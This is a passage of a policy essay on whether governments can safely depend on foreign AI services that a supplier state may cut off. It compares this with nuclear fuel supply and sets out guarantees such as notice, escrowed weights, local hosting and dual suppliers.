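Suppose the service is worth 100, the fallback is worth 70 and an unprepared move costs 200. The right-hand side is 30 ÷ 200 = 0.15, so the ministry should use the service as long as the annual risk is below 0.15 ÷ 1.15, or about 13 per cent. If it has already tested the fallback and a move would cost only 40, the limit rises to about 43 per cent. Neither limit depends on how much the ministry cares about the future, because it faces the same comparison every year until a cut-off comes.

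Keeping a fallback ready costs money too. At an annual risk of 10 per cent, reducing the cost of a move from 200 to 40 saves 16 a year on average, so the ministry should pay up to 16 a year to keep the fallback ready. If it costs 10 a year, the highest risk worth taking falls from 43 to about 29 per cent.

The historical record is too short to show whether the real risk is above or below these limits. But the limits of 13 and 43 per cent apply to a cut-off that forces the ministry onto its fallback permanently, unlike the 18-day interruption in June. If the ministry loses 10 from an interruption like that, it could have one in three out of every four years and still prefer the service.

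A state with a better fallback should accept less risk of a cut-off, because it gains less from the service. If open models improve until the fallback is worth 90, an unprepared ministry should tolerate an annual risk of only about 5 per cent. If the fallback is worth only 40, the limit is about 23 per cent. A state may therefore have good reason to accept revocable access for the work it does worst without the service, such as finding flaws in its banks' software. But a cut-off would probably also do more harm there, which would lower the limit.

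### What will a state give up for access?

Suppose the supplier in an access bargain asks for a commitment, such as data-centre inspections, that imposes a burden of *k* a year on the recipient, net of any benefit from the commitment itself. Suppose also that the supplier cuts off violators immediately and permanently, and never cuts off anyone else.

A state that breaks its commitment saves *k* a year. It loses *s* − *w* a year and pays *L* once. If it values each year at 0.9 times the year before, paying *L* once is as bad as paying 0.1 × *L* every year from now on. It will therefore keep a commitment that costs less than:

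(*s* − *w*) + 0.1 × *L*

With the earlier numbers, that is 30 + 20 = 50 a year for an unprepared state and 30 + 4 = 34 for one with a tested fallback. If the state already runs free weights that are as good as the service, it has nothing to lose from a cut-off, and the supplier cannot use access to obtain even a minor commitment. Clayton and colleagues include the same limit in their theory, where a supplier that threatens to withdraw access can extract no more than the recipient would lose without it.

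A state that hasn't yet joined will accept less than one that has. It has nothing to move, so it compares the fallback with the service minus the burden of the commitment, and would sign if that burden were no more than 30 a year. Once it depends on the service and has no tested fallback, it would accept a burden of up to 50. The supplier could gain the difference of 20 by raising its demands after the ministry had built its helpline, and a far-sighted ministry would take this into account before signing.

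With a tested fallback, the difference is only 4, so the supplier has less to gain by breaking its promise and the promise is easier to believe. An honest supplier loses very little from the testing, since a new member would never have agreed to more than 30 anyway. A supplier state that objects to its partners' fallbacks gives them a reason to build more.

So far only violators lose access. If a state can also lose access after keeping its commitments, it has less reason to join. The table assumes that the state meets each year's commitment before it learns whether access will last.

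| Annual risk of a cut-off despite compliance | Highest annual cost accepted, unprepared | Highest annual cost accepted, tested fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 30 |
| 5% | 18.5 | 26.5 |
| 10% | 7 | 23 |
| 15% | Nothing | 19.5 |
| 20% | Nothing | 16 |

The last column leaves out the cost of keeping the fallback ready. Even so, an unprepared state is far more sensitive to arbitrary cut-offs than a prepared one. At a 10 per cent risk of a cut-off, it would still use the service but would give up less than a quarter of what it would have given for reliable access.

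Arbitrary cut-offs also reduce the supplier's leverage over states that have already joined. With a 20 per cent risk of such a cut-off, the largest burden that an unprepared member would accept to avoid certain expulsion falls from 50 to 40. If the member were equally likely to lose access whether or not it complied, it would have no reason to comply. The June order applied regardless of how foreign governments had behaved, including Britain's, which had helped to test Fable 5.

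### Enforcement against trust

The power that a supplier needs to enforce a bargain also makes its promises harder to trust. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) calls the general problem the assurance dilemma, in which the steps a government takes to make its threats believable can make its promises of restraint less believable. The book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, gives the example of the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which hackers encrypted the files on about 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 to restore them. The threat was credible because the hackers had already carried it out, but after a week only about 300 victims had paid. Many of the others doubted that paying would get their files back.

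According to the same chapter, coercion often fails because the target expects to suffer whatever it does. South Africa's government refused to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s partly because it believed sanctions over apartheid would continue even if it signed. A recipient state could draw a similar conclusion if it thought the June order came from Anthropic's quarrel with the administration, since no foreign customer could have settled that quarrel.

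The chapter also describes coercers who lose control of their own coalition. For example, Congress, Microsoft or the European Union could cut off an Indian company, as happened to Nayara, even if the Commerce Department kept its word to India. Compliance can also lead to new demands. A state that lets inspectors into its data centres may reveal Chinese equipment that Washington didn't know about, and then be told to remove it.

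*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that whether a state's assurances are believed depends on its power and its reputation for restraint. The American reputation was already poor before June. In April, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) called Washington's policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and advised US-aligned states to be careful about relying on AI systems they did not control. It also recommended more control over who can run queries on AI models, which queries they can run, and at what scale. Both recommendations are sensible, but they work against each other, because more precise control over use makes it easier for the United States to single out one partner.

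A dominant power may gain by limiting its own freedom to coerce. In the theory of Clayton and colleagues, countries that fear pressure subsidise domestic alternatives and restrict the foreign service. In the simplest version they stop using it completely, and everyone ends up poorer. If the dominant power binds itself to rules, other countries stay in its network, and it keeps more influence than if it had made no commitment. Real governments react much less drastically, as Europe did with GPS. But the theory still gives Washington a selfish reason for restraint, and other states can depend on that more than on generosity.

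Recipient states may want the supplier to keep some power to enforce limits on AI use. In a separate paper in *Econometrica*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) show that a dominant power's threats can also help others cooperate when they could not enforce an agreement themselves. Kenya might accept limits on dangerous uses of AI more readily if it knew that its neighbours would lose access for breaking them. It would care a great deal about who decided whether a state had broken them, a question that has long arisen in the supply of nuclear fuel.

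### Where the model is too simple

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026), a paper on armed forces that use commercial models, notes that a supplier can narrow access, delay it or raise its price without cutting it off, and that the possibility alone changes each side's bargaining power. For a pension helpline, such partial restrictions and price rises may be a more realistic danger than a sudden shutdown. In the model, a supplier could charge a dependent ministry up to 20 a year more than it would have agreed to at the start, and the ministry would still pay, leaving no cut-off for newspapers to report.

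The assumption that suppliers catch violators immediately overstates suppliers' leverage. If detection takes a year, the violator keeps the service for that year without honouring its commitment, and the most that an unprepared state would bear falls from 50 to 45. If detection takes five years, it falls to about 30. The threat of a cut-off is therefore a poor way to enforce commitments that are easy to break in secret.

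The model also compares average outcomes, but ministers will face a single actual outcome. A government that could fall over unpaid pensions might refuse a risk well below 13 per cent. A minister who expects to leave next year might accept a much higher one, because a successor will probably have to deal with the consequences. The cost of moving also depends on how many others are moving. If an order cuts off every foreign government at once, they will all be competing for the same chips and engineers.

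Some recipients can retaliate against a supplier that cuts them off. A Stanford FSI memo mentions critical minerals, cheap energy, valuable local data and a large market as sources of leverage, but warns that a state may be able to use such leverage only once before suppliers find alternatives. India and Brazil have something to bargain with, but it is less clear what a small state without minerals or a large market could threaten. The same memo reports that many governments see catastrophic AI risks as remote, so they would see a safety commitment almost entirely as a burden and want more in return for it than a government that shared the supplier's fears.

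The most important simplification is that the service and the fallback keep the same value forever. Free weights that match today's service remove the supplier's leverage only while they keep up. Once they fall behind, the supplier regains leverage by controlling the next model. Suppose a state's copy is as good as the service this year, then falls a further 2 behind every year because nobody publishes anything better. If the state values each year at 0.9 times the year before, it would accept a commitment costing up to 18 a year to stay in the bargain, even though it would lose nothing in the first year by leaving.

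How much leverage suppliers regain depends on whether open releases keep pace with closed models. If open models stay a few months behind the best closed ones, a state can replace its copy regularly and needs to concede little, except for the few tasks where those months matter. If closed models pull far ahead, even a state that has downloaded open weights will want what the supplier is withholding. China could gain the same kind of influence, without recalling any weights it has already released, by publishing its next models late or licensing them only to its partners.

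## Which guarantees could make revocable access acceptable?

Supplier states can withhold nuclear fuel, as they can AI access, and governments have long tried to guarantee one another a supply of it. India and Iran had agreements with Western suppliers but did not get all the fuel they expected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later set up a fuel reserve for countries whose supply fails.

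### Tarapur

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply the Tarapur power station, north of Mumbai, with low-enriched uranium for 30 years. This fuel is far too weak for a bomb. India accepted inspections at Tarapur and promised to use no other enriched uranium there until 1993. The foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, gave the lower house of parliament India's account of what followed, recorded in Lok Sabha's *Reported decision of United States Government to terminate nuclear fuel supply agreement* (1981).

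India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Four years later the U.S. Congress passed a law that would soon require foreign customers to open all their nuclear sites to inspectors, including sites that used no American fuel. India refused, arguing that a new American law could not change an existing agreement that had the force of a treaty.

President Carter wanted to keep supplying the fuel. According to Lok Sabha (1978), he had told India's parliament in January 1978 that shipments would come. But in May 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses such exports, would not approve two of them. The State Department held that India had applied early enough to escape the new condition. The NRC thought this view was inconsistent with the government's own earlier testimony. In June, Carter himself authorised the export of 39,718 kilograms in *Export of Special Nuclear Material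 and Components to India* (Carter, 1980). The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to stop him, but the Senate allowed the export by 48 votes to 46, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. India received one of the two shipments.

India then asked for an assurance of uninterrupted supply. The American government formally replied that the agreement made an assurance unnecessary, but informally told India that more fuel would be hard to get. In April 1981 American officials said their law left no hope of further deliveries and suggested ending the agreement amicably. When a member of parliament asked about going to the International Court of Justice, Rao answered that India did not want to go to any court. He wanted to know whether the agreement would survive.

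In July 1982 the United States proposed France as a substitute fuel supplier for the Tarapur plant on the same terms, and India accepted. By October French officials wanted safeguards to continue after the agreement expired in 1993, as the Americans had wanted, according to Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982), a record of the upper house. France supplied the fuel, but as the agreement neared its end, it offered to continue only if India joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to India Environment Portal's *France stops supply of uranium*. Switching to a second supplier from the same alliance kept the reactors running but brought much the same conditions.

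Tarapur is a warning against relying on a president's word, or even a treaty, when a legislature and a regulator can block delivery. It helped India that the United States had something to lose by stopping supply. Carter explained that if the United States broke the agreement, India might consider itself free to reprocess its used American fuel, which would yield plutonium. A recipient state could create a similar incentive in an AI agreement by making its own commitments lapse if access ends.

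### Eurodif and the fuel bank

Iran raised a different complaint in a letter reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication datée du 1er mars 2010 reçue du Représentant permanent* (2010). It indirectly owned 10 per cent of Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company based in France, and had lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion, but it had never received any enrichment from the company. Iran also wrote that the United States had kept more than $2 million that Iran had paid for research reactor fuel that never arrived.

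The letter leaves out Iran's part in the dispute. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled much of the nuclear programme and demanded that France repay Iran's loan, a debt France settled in 1991. Iran's shares still gave it no practical way to get enriched uranium out of a plant under French law. A developing state that buys shares in an American AI company, or helps pay for its data centre, would be in a similar position during a cut-off.

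The IAEA's reserve removes the supplier state from the decision. The agency owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, stored at a plant in Kazakhstan. That is enough to fill the core of one large reactor or refuel it three times, according to Jawerth, in *Fully Stocked and Operational*. Donors, including the United States, the European Union and Kuwait, pledged $150 million to set up the reserve and run it until 2036. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the IAEA also needed transit agreements with Russia and China.

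A state can buy from the bank only as a last resort. The IAEA sets five conditions:

1. Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant.
2. The state cannot get fuel on the market, from another government or by any other means.
3. The IAEA's latest report found that the state had not diverted declared nuclear material.
4. The IAEA's board is not considering any problem with inspections in that state.
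5. The state has an agreement that opens all its nuclear material to inspection.

The agency's director general decides whether a request meets criteria agreed in advance, which is better for the buyer than a fresh political vote on each request. The buyer pays the full cost of restocking. But neither of the best-known complainants, India and Iran, would have qualified. India had no agreement covering all its sites, and the board was considering Iran's case in 2010.

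Several developing states feared that richer countries would use a guaranteed supply as an argument against letting others enrich uranium. Brazil, Argentina and South Africa were among those that abstained when the board approved the bank in December 2010. The IAEA insists that the bank does not affect any member's right to its own fuel facilities. That settles the legal question, but a supplier can still apply political pressure. A state offered guaranteed access to a foreign AI model might likewise suspect that it will next be asked to give up its own.

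### Where the comparison with fuel fails

A reactor uses fuel slowly, so if supply is cut off, the operator has months or years to respond. In October 1982 a member of the Indian parliament cited the prime minister's estimate that Tarapur's fuel stock would last until 1984. An API customer has no such stock, and Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours.

Unlike reactor fuel, weights are not used up when a model runs, so a bank of weights could supply every member at once and still have its original copy. But this also makes a supplier much less willing to fill the bank, because released weights can spread without limit, while ninety tonnes of fuel can do only limited harm. A stored model also falls further behind newer ones every month, whereas enriched uranium keeps for decades. Replacing a model takes more work too, since a ministry has to test its pension answers again,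 while French uranium did the same job at Tarapur as American uranium.

### What could a supplier offer?

| Arrangement | Status in late 2026 | Who can still stop it | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria, notice and arbitration | Proposed in part | The supplier or its government, after notice | Time to move and perhaps compensation |
| Exemption for essential services | Proposed | Whoever controls the list | The listed services |
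| Closed model run by a local operator | Exists in several forms | The supplier, by withholding keys or updates | Machines, data and a model that may expire |
| Weights in escrow | Only a possibility for leading models | Anyone able to block the release | A working copy, once released |
| Jointly governed host | Proposed in outline | The host state, the members or the chip supplier | A vote and a share of the machines |
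| Suppliers in two rival jurisdictions | Available now | Each supplier, for its own service | The other service |
| Foreign service with open weights at home | Available now | The foreign supplier, for its service only | A complete fallback |

### Notice and arbitration

Woodward and Rogoyski want supplier governments to publish their criteria for restricting a model, consult before they act and provide remedies. They also advise customers to seek notice and transition terms in their contracts. A company's promise of notice covers only its own decisions, because the company must obey a government order at once. Notice is worth much more if the government promises it too. The US Commerce Department could make that promise under existing law. China's draft would not require licences for API use, so it would not prevent a Chinese company from giving notice.

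A government worried about a model's hacking ability will not want to leave it running for another six months. It could still withdraw the newest model immediately and promise to keep an older one available. The June order spared Anthropic's older models, so Washington could have kept such a promise that month without changing the order.

Arbitrators could decide whether a cut-off met the published criteria. Woodward and Rogoyski do not specify arbitration, and no AI agreement with a developing state seems to include it for a government-ordered cut-off. As with Tarapur, Congress could still end the service, because a new statute overrides an earlier treaty in American courts, even if the United States then owed compensation under international law. An arbitration panel could award money, but it could not make an American company continue the service against its government's orders.

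Compensation is more reliable if the supplier deposits the money in advance with a bank in a third country. In the Eurodif dispute, Iran's money was in France, so France had the advantage while the two governments argued. A deposit by the supplier would reverse that. For a helpline giving 20,000 answers a day, about $1.07 million would buy the 16 chips that Kimi K3 needs and pay for staff and electricity for a year. If the deposit covered the full cost of moving, it would also remove the supplier's reason to raise its demands later.

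Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read such promises as an admission that these services remain exposed to American law. The service might stay off for months during a lawsuit, and the promises do not cover Africa or Latin America. A supplier that agrees to notice and arbitration cannot act as quickly and may lose some money, but it keeps control of the model.

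### Exemptions for essential services

American sanctions already exempt food and medicine, and the Commerce Department could write a similar exemption for hospitals, benefit payments or water systems that use AI. In June the department exempted some critical infrastructure operators, but only American ones. China's draft would not require an export licence for such services to use an API. Woodward and Rogoyski propose schemes that keep access open for allied states' cybersecurity agencies and infrastructure operators when other users lose it. A developing state would want the same treatment without having to be an ally.

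A pension helpline is easy to exempt from a cutoff because it poses little danger. It also needs the exemption least, since an open model can handle most of its tasks. A national cybersecurity team has no equally good substitute, but it wants the ability that the supplier fears. If Washington exempted that team, it could no longer isolate a dangerous model completely.

The company must also be able to recognise exempt customers when an order arrives. Anthropic could not sort its users in time in June, so a recipient state would have to register its essential accounts beforehand. A foreign government could then use that register to see which accounts to threaten. The recipient state could reduce this risk by giving the company only account numbers and having an independent auditor confirm what the accounts are for. The state should also insist on notice before anyone removes an account from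 the list, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick reserved the right to change June's list at any time.

### A closed model run by a local operator

Meinhardt and colleagues describe three ways American cloud companies sell more local control. In the first, the American company runs the cloud and adds technical protections. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys elsewhere. This prevents Microsoft from reading their data but does not guarantee that the service will keep running.

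In the second, a local company is in charge. S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, runs a cloud built on Google's technology, and Bleu, a French joint venture, does the same with Microsoft's. This makes it harder for American authorities to demand data, though the local operator still relies on an American company for its technology. Amazon's European cloud has separate systems and staff who live in the EU, but Amazon owns it.

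The third is a cloud with no connection to the provider's global network, run by security-cleared local staff. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell such clouds, mostly for defence and intelligence work, and a Malaysian company operates one based on Google's technology. This kind of cloud should keep working even if Washington orders the provider to cut off service, though Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how isolated these systems are. A buyer could test the isolation by disconnecting the installation for a month before paying the full price.

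OpenAI offers governments another form of local hosting. By June 2026 it had 18 country programmes, about half of them involving data centres that could run its models locally. Governments can adapt the models but cannot inspect or change the underlying systems. OpenAI has shelved its British data-centre project, so a partner can lose this kind of access before it begins.

A contract could guarantee that a local copy works for a set period without the supplier's help. The supplier would encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could read them, using a key that expired after a year, and would renew the key every month. If it stopped renewing, the ministry would still have at least 11 months of service, much as a reactor can keep running on the fuel already in its core. No supplier seems to offer these terms for a leading model, but the necessary components exist. The supplier would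 still protect its weights from copying, but it could no longer shut the service down at once or, on a disconnected system, see how people used the model.

An American developer can generally send closed weights to most countries without a licence, though the Commerce Department could forbid this in another letter. It might also order the local operator to stop. The operator could physically continue but would risk American penalties. Under the draft rules, a Chinese developer would need a licence for a foreign installation.

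### Weights in escrow

Companies that buy important software sometimes ask the seller to deposit its source code with a third party, called an escrow agent. The agent hands over the code if the seller goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. In April 2025 Microsoft made a similar promise for its European cloud. It said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if Microsoft had to suspend service. No developer seems to have made this offer for a leading model's weights.

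In an AI version, the developer could store an encrypted copy of the model on machines in the recipient state, together with the software needed to run it. The developer would split the decryption key into five parts, so that any three can rebuild the key but two reveal nothing about it. The recipient and the supplier state would hold one part each, and three neutral institutions would hold the others. If a cut-off lasts 60 days and arbitrators have not found that the recipient broke the agreement, the holders may release their parts. The recipient already has one part and needs only two of the neutral institutions to release theirs, so the supplier state cannot block the release alone. An 18-day cut-off like the one in June would be too short to allow a release.

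US law would probably restrict the release more than the deposit. For most countries, US export rules do not treat storing securely encrypted technology abroad as an export, but they can treat handing over the key as one. An order against the model would therefore also forbid the release. At least two key holders would have to be outside US jurisdiction and willing to risk penalties. China's draft would probably require a licence for the original deposit, because the weights are unpublished.

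A supplier gives up more under escrow than under any other arrangement, because it can never recover a released copy. Escrow also works badly in a real emergency, because if a government cut off a model for being too dangerous, the agreement would put that model permanently outside the government's control. A developer might reasonably agree to deposit last year's model, which would be good enough for a helpline but less useful to an attacker than the current one.

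### A jointly governed host

The international AI agency that Belfield proposes would also share the benefits of AI, which it could do by owning data centres and running models for its members. The closest working precedent is the fuel bank, where the IAEA owns the uranium and Kazakhstan's authorities are responsible for its safety. A bank of models would similarly depend on its host state, which could cut the power or seize the machines. An agreement giving the site legal immunity would help, as would a second site in another country.

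A host that ran closed models would need the developers to give it the weights. The US government could forbid this with a letter, and China's draft would require a licence. A host that ran open weights would still need a supply of chips, but it wouldn't need either country's permission for the model.

Sharing would also make a fallback much cheaper. If ten governments each gave 20,000 answers a day through the 64-chip service described earlier, they would together use just under 60 per cent of its capacity. Each would pay about $116,000 a year, compared with about $100,000 for Kimi K3's API. Demand from neighbours in the same time zone would peak at the same time, so they would need to agree whose questions come first. Woodward and Rogoyski point to Europe's shared supercomputers as a model for pooling. A small state would then depend on its neighbours, so it would want to keep its own copy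 of the weights in case relations broke down.

### Two rival suppliers

A ministry can already buy one service from an American company and another from a Chinese one. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend using at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different supplier states. Ito (2026), in *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US*, adds that restricting a model has much less strategic value if users can easily switch. Ito's reasoning is sound, though he has a commercial interest in this advice because he co-founded Sakana, the Japanese company that advertised a model as free of export control risk.

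If each supplier had an independent 10 per cent chance of cutting off the ministry in a given year, both would do so in the same year only 1 per cent of the time. In practice the risks are linked, because a disaster caused by AI could lead both governments to restrict exports, and Washington might require the ministry to drop its Chinese supplier in return for chips, as it did with Chinese equipment in the Gulf. India's experience after promising to use only American fuel at Tarapur is a good reason to refuse exclusive deals.

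Switching also has to work in practice. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing portability into technical standards and government purchasing. For the helpline, that means keeping the prompts and documents in a form either model can use, and testing both models every few months. Neither US law nor China's draft generally prevents a ministry from buying both services. The suppliers keep full control of their models but lose some leverage over the customer. Using both services exposes the ministry's questions to two foreign governments instead of one, so the ministry should not send its most sensitive questions to either service.

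### A foreign service with open weights at home

The last arrangement doesn't depend on anyone's promise. Woodward and Rogoyski advise storing the weights locally and regularly practising switching to them. They note that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs US national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep operational control of their systems. The US government would therefore have a weak case for objecting if Ghana did the same.

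They put the cost of domestic machines for government and critical infrastructure at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Many low-income states could not afford that, though a single helpline would cost far less. American law and China's draft both leave published weights free to use. The supplier keeps control of its own model, and its promises become easier to believe when the customer has a tested fallback, according to the model described earlier.

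With a fallback like this, a state that only needs AI to answer questions about pensions can do without escrow. A state that uses the newest closed model to find flaws in its banks' software has more reason to negotiate for notice, an exemption or a local copy with a long-lasting key.

### A package for a low-income state

A low-income state such as Rwanda has few engineers and little bargaining power, so it needs terms that are cheap for the supplier and easy to enforce. A package might read:

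1. The supplier may withdraw its newest model at once for security reasons, but will keep an older one available to public services for 180 days.
2. The supplier will deposit $1.1 million for each essential service with a regional development bank, which will pay the government if access ends without a breach on its part.
3. Donors will pay for the state's share of a regional host. The host will keep up-to-date open weights and take over each essential service for one day every three months as a test.
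4. The government may export its records, prompts and documents in a standard format at any time.
5. The government's commitments under the agreement will lapse if access ends.

In return, the state could report serious misuse, ban the resale of access and accept inspections of any large data centre. These commitments would place little burden on it because it has no large data centre.

The state would probably still refuse to use only one supplier or to grant unrelated concessions, such as mining rights. It should also refuse duties that outlast the service, which India resisted in its talks with the Americans and the French. The supplier may reasonably want an exception to the fifth clause for the most dangerous uses, such as help with biological weapons, since a dispute over a helpline would not justify allowing them. The state might turn down a "sovereign" data centre financed by a loan,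 because it would still be repaying the debt after the chips were obsolete.

### A package for a middle-income state

Brazil has engineers, public computing projects and a market that suppliers want. It could ask for more:

1. A Brazilian operator will run the closed model in Brazil, with a key that lasts a year and that the supplier renews every month.
2. When the supplier releases a new model, it will place the previous one in escrow under the five-part key.
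3. The supplier state will publish its criteria, consult Brazil before any restriction and accept arbitration with compensation.
4. Named network-defence teams will keep access to the newest model unless they misuse it.
5. Brazil may buy models from any country and keep open weights on its own machines.

Brazil would offer more in return, including inspections, checks on where its chips are and strict security for the closed weights. Washington might well reject the second and third clauses because they limit its freedom to act in an emergency. The first and fifth clauses would still be useful by themselves.

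Brazil would probably refuse any ban on Chinese or open models, and any mechanism that let a foreign government switch off Brazil's chips. It would also insist on continuing to train its own models, much as it has kept its own uranium enrichment. It would have good reason not to let any essential service depend entirely on the newest closed model, because the supplier could end access within a year even with the longest-lasting key in this package.
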